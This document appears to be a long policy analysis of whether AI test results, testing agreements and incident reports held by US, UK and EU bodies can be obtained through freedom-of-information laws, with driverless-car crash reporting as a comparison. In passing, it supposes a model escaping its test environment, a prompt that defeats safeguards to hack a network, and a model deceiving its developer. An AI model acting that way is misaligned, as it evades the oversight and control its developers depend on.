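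The government has a strong case for withholding the draft executive order. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. Courts protect such exchanges under the deliberative and attorney-client privileges. The government must still show foreseeable harm, but it can plausibly argue that lawyers would write less candidly if they expected publication within months. The group could ask for any sentence that only names a statute. If the draft contains no such sentence, the public will at least know that the searched files contain no other statement of the programs' legal basis.

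### Government rules and company submissions

The trusted-partner records resemble both a government rule and a company's submission, because officials wrote them using customer lists that companies keep private. Under Exemption 4, the government can argue, as the FAA did about its comments on Boeing's submissions, that its own words would reveal companies' confidential information. The group's best reply is that a list of approved partners is not a customer list, since it shows whom officials chose. An organization's status would also no longer be confidential if the organization had announced it.

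The lawsuit does not ask for the documents that developers supply for a review, such as test results and accounts of a model's weaknesses. If the judge orders release of the framework because it is the government's working policy, that reasoning will not extend to a company's report, which is not policy. The framework's text could still affect later requests for such reports, because a promise of confidentiality, or a warning that officials might publish some results, would bear on any claim under Exemption 4.

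A ruling on *Klamath* would have a more direct effect. If the judge finds that AI companies are outsiders with their own interests, agencies cannot use Exemption 5 to withhold correspondence with them about a model, and will have to justify each redaction on commercial or security grounds. If the judge instead treats the companies as consultants, a safety analysis that a developer wrote at officials' request might count as an internal government document.

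The 2015 act could matter most for company submissions, such as a developer's report to ONCD on how a model broke out of its test environment. If even a customer list falls under the act, so would nearly all of that report, and the agency would not have to show that release would cause harm. If the judge holds the government to the act's definitions, the agency would have to withhold the method of escape but could not use the act to withhold the model's name, the date or the damage.

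A ruling on Exemption 1 would apply least to other records, because officials could leave the review procedure unclassified and still classify a test showing that a model can break into a power company's network. The President's order already provides for secret benchmarks. But one valid exemption is enough to withhold a record. If the judge accepts that the framework and the 28 records are classified in full, the court will not have to decide whether companies are outsiders or what the 2015 act covers, and the next requester will have to argue both points from the beginning.

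## Model test results held by the US and UK testing institutes

The US and British governments each have a body that tests AI models, often before release, and both were doing this before the White House wrote its review framework. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, so FOIA covers its records. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which answers requests for the institute's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Neither body can compel a developer to submit a model. As of early December 2026, no court or information regulator in either country appears to have ruled on a request for test results, so the best guides are the statutes themselves and rulings on other kinds of records.

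### What CAISI holds

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* calls each agreement a "Memorandum of Understanding". The center later renegotiated both and, in May 2026, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

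The center should therefore have scores, descriptions of its methods, correspondence with developers and comments from other agencies. But if testers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer may keep logs that the center never copies, and FOIA doesn't cover those.

The agreements do not appear to be public. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department removed its web page about them within a week of the May announcement. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

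### The instruction to stop publishing

The center used to publish some results on American models. In late 2024, it and the British institute released joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By September 2025, it was leaving more of the reporting to the companies. NIST (2025) announced that joint testing had led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their security, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details.

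In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the President's new executive order on AI. The Journal named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials were reportedly worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

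That description is too broad, because the center has kept publishing on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on July 17, five weeks after the reported instruction, and compares the model's hacking ability and safeguards with those of American models. That month the center and the British institute also published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and NIST later posted an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The center also still issues guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI, and the center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.) The pause seems to apply mainly to the center's own reports on American developers'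 models, the reports for which a records request would be most useful.

Members of both parties have objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify both the block on the center's reports and the removal of the agreement details. He also cited reports that the center had begun omitting findings on propaganda and censorship from its assessments of Chinese models.

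An instruction to stop publishing does not exempt records from FOIA. If a researcher requested the results on an American model, NIST would still need an exemption that fits, and would usually have to show foreseeable harm. The researcher could cite the 2024 reports, in which the government released similar results without any obvious injury to the developers. NIST could answer that newer models are more dangerous, or that the developers had agreed to the earlier releases. The researcher could also request the June instruction itself. If it exists in writing, it is a decision, so NIST would have difficulty claiming the deliberative process privilege.

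The lawsuit over the White House's framework will not settle these questions, because Protect Democracy did not ask for test results or send its request to NIST. No request for the center's test results on American models appears to have become public.

Public access may come to depend more on which agency does the testing than on any argument about exemptions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page assigns the center to lead "unclassified evaluations", while the executive order gives the National Security Agency a central role in a classified process. A 1959 secrecy statute specific to that agency lets it withhold almost anything about its activities. The Associated Press also reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A copy of a test result in the center's files would remain subject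 to FOIA, but a result held only by the National Security Agency would be nearly impossible to obtain.

### Are the agreements cooperative research agreements?

The answer to this question could decide a request for the center's results. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, with a company. Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources to a specified research project, but the government may not contribute money. The Department of Justice lists the statute's confidentiality clause under Exemption 3, so an agency that withholds records under it doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause foreseeable harm.

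The clause has two parts:

- An agency must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from the company in the course of the work. This protection has no time limit.
- An agency may withhold results of the joint work for up to five years, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company.

The second part fills a gap in Exemption 4, which covers only information "obtained from a person". A score that government testers produce is arguably the government's own information. In *Bloomberg L.P. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York held that details of emergency loans were not obtained from the borrowing banks, because the Federal Reserve banks had generated those details by deciding to lend. NIST could reply, as the FAA did in the 737 MAX case, that its findings would reveal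 what the company had supplied. That reply is convincing for a passage about a model's internal design but weaker for a score alone, especially once customers can test the released model themselves. If the agreement is a CRADA, NIST can avoid this argument for five years, which is longer than most models stay in use.

The available evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the developers' agreements are not CRADAs. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. The center does label other agreements CRADAs. It has one with OpenMined, a nonprofit, according to NIST, and another with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for models.

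The label may not be decisive, because the statute defines a CRADA by its substance and includes "any agreement" that meets the definition. A developer that lends a model and engineers to a joint study with government scientists is contributing resources to research, and NIST mentioned "targeted research" as well as evaluations when it described the May agreements. A requester could argue that a general promise of access to future models does not specify a research project. A particular study could also have its own CRADA under a broader memorandum. The sensible first request is therefore for the agreements themselves, since their terms would show which statute the parties had in mind and what they agreed about publication.

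Even a CRADA does not require joint results to be kept secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale developed with the center and ran on roughly 30 models. Scale published its overall findings, including that models usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. It withheld the test data so that developers could not train models on it. NIST could likewise release the scores from a results report without the questions.

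Congress may make the distinction less important. H.R. 9363, a pending House bill, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. In the June text from the House Science Committee (2026), the center's tasks include measuring national security risks and helping companies and agencies exchange information. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, reports that the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared. Developers could then block publication of their own submissions, whatever the agreement was called. It is less clear that they could block publication of scores the government produced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

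### What the British institute publishes

The UK institute has almost six times the funding of the American center, CAISI, and more than three times its staff, so it probably holds more results. It has published some itself. In May 2024 it reported tests of five models from major developers but identified them only by color, so readers could see how capable the models were but not which company had done badly. Developers also publish some of the institute's findings. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered, and none from CAISI.

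A developer's report is convenient, but the developer chooses what goes into it. A requester who wanted findings the developer left out would need the institute's own version.

The UK institute has no special exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, although Parliament did exclude another new research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, when it created that agency in 2022. In 2025 the technology department gave New Scientist the prompts that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT in his official role. The release is an encouraging sign that the department is willing to answer requests, but because the prompts were a minister's words, it gives little indication of how the department would treat a company's secrets.

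### The British exemptions

Anyone in the world can make a request under the Act. The department has 20 working days to reply, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest. It can refuse a request if finding the material would take more than about 24 hours of work, so it would probably refuse a request for every email with OpenAI but not a request for one named report.

The exemptions most likely to apply are these:

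| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test? |
|---|---|---|
| 22A | Unfinished research that someone intends to publish, if early release would cause harm | Yes |
| 23 | Information from, or about, the intelligence agencies | No |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 27 | International relations, including confidential information from another state | Yes |
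| 35 | The formulation of government policy | Yes |
| 41 | Information that someone gave in confidence | Not in the Act, but one enters through the law of confidence |
| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes |

Section 23 is the strictest obstacle. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Anything that GCHQ supplied, even indirectly, is exempt without a public-interest test. The results of a hacking test that the two bodies ran together could be withheld for that reason alone, while those of a biology test by the institute's own scientists would be subject to section 24 and its public-interest test.

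Section 41 applies only if the department obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would give that person a valid claim for breach of confidence. Courts reject such a claim when the public interest in disclosure is strong enough, so a requester can still argue public interest even though the Act seems to rule that argument out. The requester has the harder task, because the law of confidence presumes that people should keep promises of secrecy.

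The words "obtained from" raise the same problem for test results as they do in the United States, and they also matter for the testing agreements. *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006) concerned a council's agreement with the airline Ryanair about the use of the council's airport. The tribunal held that section 41 does not normally cover a contract, because the two sides agree on its terms and neither obtains them from the other. It also found that the public interest favored release despite the commercial exemption. A researcher seeking the institute's agreement with a developer could rely on that reasoning, though the ruling does not bind later tribunals and a technical annex written by the developer might still qualify as confidential. Britain has already published broad partnership memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it harder to argue that every term of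 such arrangements is sensitive.

Section 35 gives officials room to discuss policy in private, but once they have made a decision, it no longer covers statistical information that informed the decision. If ministers used a table of test scores to choose an AI policy and then announced the policy, the department would need a different exemption to withhold the table.

### One report, two requests

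Suppose a developer lends both institutes an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. Testers find that it can break into a simulated company network, and that a particular prompt gets the version with safeguards to do the same. The two institutes write a joint report, and officials in each country attach advice for their superiors. Four months after the model goes on sale, a reporter asks both governments for all their records of the testing.

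| Part of the file | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name and test dates | Good case for release | Good case for release |
| The institutes' scores | Open; a CRADA could close them for five years | Open; depends on the public-interest test |
| The words that defeat the safeguards | Withholding likely if classified; otherwise uncertain | Withholding likely |
| The developer's account of the model's design | Withholding likely | Withholding likely |
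| Officials' advice | Withholding likely | Open once ministers have decided |

British officials can withhold a dangerous passage in a test result under section 24 without having classified it, if secrecy is reasonably necessary for national security, and few people would think the public interest required its release. American officials have more difficulty withholding an unclassified passage. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped agencies from using an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold security-sensitive material, in that case maps and data about explosives stored at a naval base. The justices pointed to classification as one alternative. NIST could ask an official with the necessary authority to classify the passage after the request arrived, or argue under Exemption 4 that it reveals the product's design. The Exemption 4 argument is awkward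 because government testers discovered the method it describes, and the main danger is to the public rather than to the company's sales.

The British reporter can make an argument for releasing the scores that the American one cannot. She can say that the model is on sale, that businesses are deciding whether to connect it to their networks, and that the government knows how well it can attack a network. The department would have to weigh that against the harm to the developer and the risk that developers would stop lending models to the institute. That risk is more serious for the institute than it was for regulators with powers to demand documents, because a developer can withdraw. The department would need evidence that this developer was likely to withdraw, which would be hard to find if the company already publishes the institute's findings in its own reports.

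The British reporter also has a cheaper way to challenge a refusal. After asking the department to reconsider, she can complain for free to the Information Commissioner, who can read the withheld material and order its release. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. The American reporter would have to go to court to get such an order.

The American reporter could also file a request in Britain, because the British Act is open to foreigners. The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, so the British department may hold copies of unpublished CAISI work. The department could cite section 27 to withhold information that the US government supplied in confidence, and it would have a reasonable case if the US government objected to release. But it would have to weigh the public interest before refusing, and the instruction that stopped CAISI's reports does not bind British officials.

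## Crash reports from driverless and driver-assisted cars

Carmakers must report crashes, whereas AI developers choose whether to lend their models to the American and British testing institutes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has ordered companies to report crashes involving cars that drive themselves, or that steer and brake while a driver supervises. The agency publishes most of what they send. This reporting is the closest precedent for the AI incident reports that California and New York now require, and it has been in place long enough to show what companies do when they may keep part of a report secret.

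### The order and its amendments

NHTSA served its first Standing General Order on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021). The recipients included carmakers, ride-hailing firms, and robotics and software companies. The order set a 24-hour deadline for crash reports. An amendment that August moved reporting to a web portal but changed little of substance. NHTSA amended the order again in April 2023.

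NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some circumstances, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed at the same time but needs a fully attentive driver. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), as sold to private owners, are Level 2 systems. Waymo's robotaxis use an automated driving system.

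| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Report within 5 days | No report on this ground alone |
| Property damage only | Report by the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some damage of $1,000 or less | No report |

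The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the end of the one-day deadline as part of an effort to streamline reporting. Under the 2025 amendment, a Level 2 crash also no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing, so total counts from before and after June 2025 are not comparable.

A company's deadline runs from the day it has "notice" of a crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company only has to determine whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, not whether its software was at fault. An attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement, even if the car rejected it. These triggers are much firmer than those in the state AI laws, which depend partly on the developer's own judgment of risk. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per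 day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The reporting duty lasts three years from April 2025. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have amended the order again, though it has consulted on extending the data collection.

### Three fields that a company may mark confidential

NHTSA settled most confidentiality questions before any company filed a report under the new version of its order. In the order, the agency tells companies that it "will not keep this information confidential", intends to publish it, and gives no assurance of confidentiality. It cites *Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on confidential business information, in which such assurances mattered. NHTSA reasons that the public can already get most facts about crashes from the police and the agency's own databases.

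A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields:

- the version of the automation system;
- whether the car was within its "operational design domain", meaning the conditions, such as types of road, speed and weather, for which the maker designed the system;
- the narrative, a written account of the crash.

The company has to tick a box for each field and, in the narrative, bracket the words it wants to protect. NHTSA may publish anything outside the brackets. The company then has to email the agency's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and copies of the report with and without the redactions. Under the order, a request does not guarantee confidentiality and should be "narrowly tailored".

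Tesla has claimed confidentiality for all three fields, and NHTSA has "routinely" granted its requests with few exceptions, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions*, which summarizes a March 2026 court ruling. NHTSA also withheld information that other manufacturers had reported, but most of the public dispute has been about Tesla's reports.

Tesla asks for confidentiality again when NHTSA follows up on a crash. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers its answers about 22 reported incidents, and a second letter, sent in March 2026, covers 8 more reports. NHTSA posted both letters in the public file of a defect investigation, so readers can see how many incidents the agency asked about, and when, but not the material Tesla marked confidential.

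Tesla does not withhold every narrative. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026 about a driverless Tesla in Dallas. The car was going straight near a work zone with two riders aboard when it drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour. One rider later said they had sought medical care. A competitor could probably learn little from that, which suggests that at least some narratives can be published in full.

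### The Washington Post's lawsuit

The Washington Post sued NHTSA in May 2024, and the case went to Judge Tanya Chutkan of the federal trial court in Washington, according to the docket on Law360. Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public* reported that the newspaper argued the agency's published data left out important facts about which technology each car was using and where and how the crashes happened. NHTSA relied on FOIA's exemptions for business secrets and, for the exact locations of crashes, personal privacy.

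Tesla joined the case to defend the redactions. It argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its software worked, and perhaps to count the crashes linked to each system. Car buyers and safety researchers would want to make the same comparison. But Exemption 4 has no public-interest test, so their interest could not outweigh a valid confidentiality claim.

On March 25, 2026, the court gave each side part of what it wanted.

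| Information | Result |
|---|---|
| Tesla's hardware and software versions | NHTSA may withhold |
| Tesla's crash narratives | NHTSA may withhold |
| Whether Teslas were within their design domain | Unresolved: harm from release still in dispute |
| The fields withheld from other makers' reports | NHTSA had not justified withholding |
| Exact crash locations | Unresolved: the court wanted more evidence on privacy |

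The outcome for Tesla differed from that for the other manufacturers because of the evidence. FOIA Advisor reports that the court looked at how each company customarily treats its own information, regardless of industry practice. NHTSA had mainly offered the companies' requests for confidentiality and its own decisions to grant them, which the court held were not enough on their own. Tesla's own filing supplied the missing evidence for at least some fields. A manufacturer that relies on the agency to defend its confidentiality claims therefore risks disclosure.

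The Post argued that the information was hardly secret, since Tesla drivers can see details of their own cars on a phone or the car's touchscreen. The court rejected this because one driver's view of one car does not reveal what a national spreadsheet would. That distinction is sensible for software versions but less obviously right for crash narratives, because an account of a single crash is often valuable to an outside researcher.

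The court also counted NHTSA's habit of granting Tesla's confidentiality requests in favor of secrecy, finding that Tesla had reasonably come to rely on it. On this reasoning, an agency that accepts confidentiality claims without much scrutiny makes them harder for the next person seeking the records to defeat. The warning in the 2025 order that a request does not guarantee confidentiality may carry little weight if NHTSA keeps granting nearly all requests. The agency could end this reliance for future reports by announcing that it will publish their narratives.

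The court then applied the foreseeable-harm rule. It required "genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests", the standard Justice Breyer proposed in *Argus Leader*, and connected that harm to the risk that others would stop submitting similar information. The second part fits this case poorly, because a carmaker that stopped reporting would face fines. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court found releasing the versions and narratives would cause competitive harm. The court was not persuaded that this was true of the design-domain field, which only records whether the car was somewhere its maker meant the system to work.

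The court thought the privacy interest in the location data was barely more than trivial, because the coordinates and addresses in the spreadsheet do not by themselves identify anyone. It saw some public interest in releasing the data but asked for more information before weighing the two interests. No final decision on the unresolved fields appears to have become public by early December 2026, about two and a half years after the Post sued.

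Another requester, who sued in 2022 for NHTSA's records on its oversight of Tesla, was less successful than The Post. In September 2025 a different judge on the same court upheld all of the agency's disputed withholdings, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). The requester conceded that the information was commercial and came from Tesla, but argued unsuccessfully that it was not confidential and that releasing it would cause no foreseeable harm.

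### Waymo's permit application in California

Waymo went to court over a different kind of safety document before any had been released. To carry passengers in driverless cars in California, a company needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo applied in early 2021 and answered the department's follow-up questions, marking parts of its application and answers as confidential. That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone, never publicly identified, had requested these documents under the California Public Records Act.

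Waymo supplied redacted copies at the DMV's invitation. The requester challenged some of the redactions without using a lawyer or going to court, and on January 20, 2022, Waymo agreed to release part of the text it had blacked out. This suggests that the first redactions were too broad. The DMV then said it would have to release everything else unless Waymo obtained a court order.

Waymo sued in Sacramento the next day. Government Technology reported that the company wanted to keep any descriptions of crashes secret. Kennedy wrote in a University of Richmond law journal that the disputed material also concerned how Waymo's cars handle sharp curves and steep hills. Waymo told the court that the redactions covered its methods for basic driving tasks, how its cars interact with support staff, and internal processes it had developed over years.

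The Sacramento County Superior Court issued a temporary order in *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) on January 31. Two weeks later the DMV filed a notice that it did not oppose a longer order, and nobody else appeared. On February 22 the court granted a preliminary injunction against releasing the unredacted papers.

Judge Shelleyanne Chang thought Waymo was very likely to win. The Public Records Act exempts records protected by other laws, including the rules of evidence, which let the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". Waymo had submitted detailed declarations that the redacted passages were trade secrets, and the judge had no evidence of fraud or injustice. She also found that release would do great harm to Waymo, and that no one had shown that delay would harm the DMV or the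 requester.

Courts are normally reluctant to grant such orders against a state agency, as the judge acknowledged. But here she heard only one side. Someone arguing for release could have said that hiding crash descriptions from people who share the road with the cars does "work injustice", or could have asked her to review the redactions one at a time. The judge discussed neither point in her ruling. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* treated the decision as a victory for Waymo, and in practice it was, since the redactions stayed. It is a weak precedent, because a preliminary injunction rests only on a prediction of who will win and the DMV did not contest it.

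A frontier developer could use the same method against any California agency that planned to release a document not covered by the special exemption for AI incident reports. The requester's best protection is to join the case immediately. Otherwise the agency may decide, as the DMV did, that it has no reason to spend money defending the request.

### What outsiders have learned from the published fields

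NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, was the first national count of its kind. It listed 392 crashes over about ten months in cars with Level 2 systems, and 273 of those cars were Teslas. The count doesn't show that Teslas were the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and could detect crashes remotely, while other makers often depended on a customer to tell them. More than one company can report the same crash. NHTSA cautions that readers need to understand the data's limits to interpret it accurately.

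Published fields have been more useful for individual deaths. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) connected a report to the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member killed by a Tesla that had crossed the median of Route 55. Without the published report, the public might have waited for a police investigation or a lawsuit to learn that driver assistance was involved. But the headline is slightly stronger than the field supports, because under the order's definition, "engaged" could mean that the system had been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, or that the driver had tried to turn it on. The redacted narrative might specify which. The headline's "Autopilot/FSD" also leaves open which product was involved, and Tesla marks the version field, which would distinguish them, as confidential.

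Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. A software fault, an unresponsive driver and a traffic jam ahead would call for different remedies, and outsiders cannot tell from the published fields which, if any, applied. Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) shows how much work reporters must do to trace fatal crashes through the files.

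Crash reports have revealed that a remote operator can take control of a driverless car and crash it, which passengers would want to know. One of four reports that Tesla filed in the summer of 2026 was classified as a collision under a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Trends are harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotaxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 414 air-bag crashes away from highways in the first nine months of 2026, up 186 percent in a year, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. Air-bag crashes were reportable before and after the 2025 amendment, so the change in the towing rule doesn't affect this comparison. The newsletter found that crashes had grown faster than miles driven. But the share of miles driven off highways also rose, from 36 to 42 percent in Tesla's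 own reports, and city driving is harder. The published fields alone don't show whether crashes rose because of a bad update, more city driving or less careful new users. A researcher who also had the software versions could check whether crashes jumped after a particular release.

After a Florida driver died in 2016 with Autopilot on, NHTSA reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen once the company added a steering feature called Autosteer. Salon (2019) reports that a skeptical researcher requested the data behind the claim, was refused, and sued successfully. The data had complete mileage figures for only a small fraction of the cars, and in that group the crash rate had risen after Autosteer was added. NHTSA's public finding had been wrong, or at least unsupported, for about two years before outsiders could test it.

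Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports continuing the order but objects to keeping any of the three fields confidential. It singles out the narratives as valuable for understanding how a crash occurred. The group cites its January 2026 survey, in which 89 percent of Americans wanted companies to be required to report self-driving collisions to regulators. That result supports mandatory reporting, but the question did not cover public access to the reports.

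### Publication by default and blanket secrecy

A reporter who hears of a serious Tesla crash can look it up in NHTSA's files without making a request, and may find the model, the month, the city, the injuries and whether the automation was engaged. California exempts AI incident reports from disclosure, so for those she can get only anonymized yearly totals. Under the federal system, the company must first mark each field it considers confidential and defend the claim in writing, while California's exemption covers a report whether or not the developer considers any of it sensitive.

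A serious weakness of NHTSA's crash report form is that a company can try to mark the entire narrative confidential, even though that field is the most likely to explain a crash. Names, dates and damage let outsiders count crashes. An AI regulator that copied the form might publish that a model had escaped its test environment but not how. It could avoid this by requiring a short account that is always public and a separate technical annex that companies could mark confidential.

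Tesla's argument that rivals could use version numbers to compare its releases is strongest while a release is new. NHTSA's order sets no date for publishing these numbers, but a regulator could publish them after a year or two, when researchers could still use the comparison but competitors would learn little about current products.

The car data can't settle whether publication makes companies write less, as defenders of blanket secrecy could argue. Companies have kept filing reports since 2021 knowing that NHTSA would publish most of the contents, which is evidence against the claim that publicity stops companies from filing reports the law requires. But outsiders can't judge how candid the redacted narratives are, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to keep even a confidential account short.

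Police, passengers and bystanders usually know about a car crash, and NHTSA relied on that when it decided that most fields in crash reports could not be business secrets. Many AI incidents are less visible. When a model deceives its own developer on the company's servers, perhaps nobody outside the company knows. Publishing even the date and the model's name would then reveal something new, and the developer could more plausibly claim that the incident's occurrence was confidential. NHTSA's reasoning therefore applies most easily to AI incidents that injure people or damage other organizations' systems, because the victims already know that something went wrong.

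## Safety reports sent to the European Commission's AI Office

Developers of the most capable AI models report not only to American states but also to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Their reports to the AI Office contain far more than California's short incident form. No EU law explicitly exempts these reports from public access, and a request for one would fall under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. The Commission would probably refuse the request without examining the report, on the ground that such files are confidential as a class. EU courts have allowed that approach for merger and cartel files but do not appear to have ruled on AI files.

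### What developers send and what they publish

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (a tenth of California's threshold), though the EU figure is under review. Developers of such models must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

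The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to produce three main kinds of document.

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it covers | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Within five business days of the company's confirming it | How the company assesses risks and when it will act on them | A summary, in some cases |
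| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market | The model, its risks and safeguards, outside evaluations, and why the company thinks release is acceptable | A summary, in some cases |
| Serious-incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the company's response | Nothing |

Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the AI Office may hold a report on a theft that hurt nobody, which California would not require a company to report. The company must update the office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

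The AI Office receives frameworks and model reports in full, apart from any redactions that national security law requires. Signatories to the code have to publish summaries only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one they have already assessed. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then meet the Act's requirements another way.

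The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It began by asking AI labs about their security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The labs' answers would be Commission documents, so a reporter could request them along with the routine filings.

### Article 78 and the rules for proceedings

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who applies the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect in particular:

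- trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code;
- effective enforcement of the Act, especially inspections and investigations;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

The transparency chapter of the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies the same duty to the technical documentation that developers supply on request.

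California exempted whole incident reports from public disclosure, whereas Article 78 lists interests to be protected. Disclosing the date of an incident, or the name of a model already on sale, would seldom harm any of those interests. However, the Commission could argue from the phrase "in particular" that the duty of confidentiality extends beyond the list.

Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, so a historian who waits until a model is obsolete to request its safety report may find that the AI Office has deleted it.

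More detailed rules took effect on August 10, 2026, for cases in which the Commission may fine a developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) bars the Commission from disclosing documents it obtained for such proceedings "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information". The Commission can require a company to identify its secrets, justify each claim, and supply a copy with the secrets blacked out. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also reject a company's claim, but must give the company a week to object and then issue a reasoned decision.

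The same regulation gives the public no right to see the Commission's file. The accused company gets access only after the Commission has notified it of preliminary findings, and normally only its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the unredacted documents. They may use what they read only in that case and related litigation.

The blacked-out versions could be valuable to requesters. The company has already removed everything it considers secret, so commercial harm would be a poor reason to withhold the rest, though the Commission could still say that release would damage its investigation. Because these provisions apply only after the Commission opens formal proceedings, it will not usually hold a blacked-out version of a model report that a company filed in the ordinary way.

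### Making a request under Regulation 1049/2001

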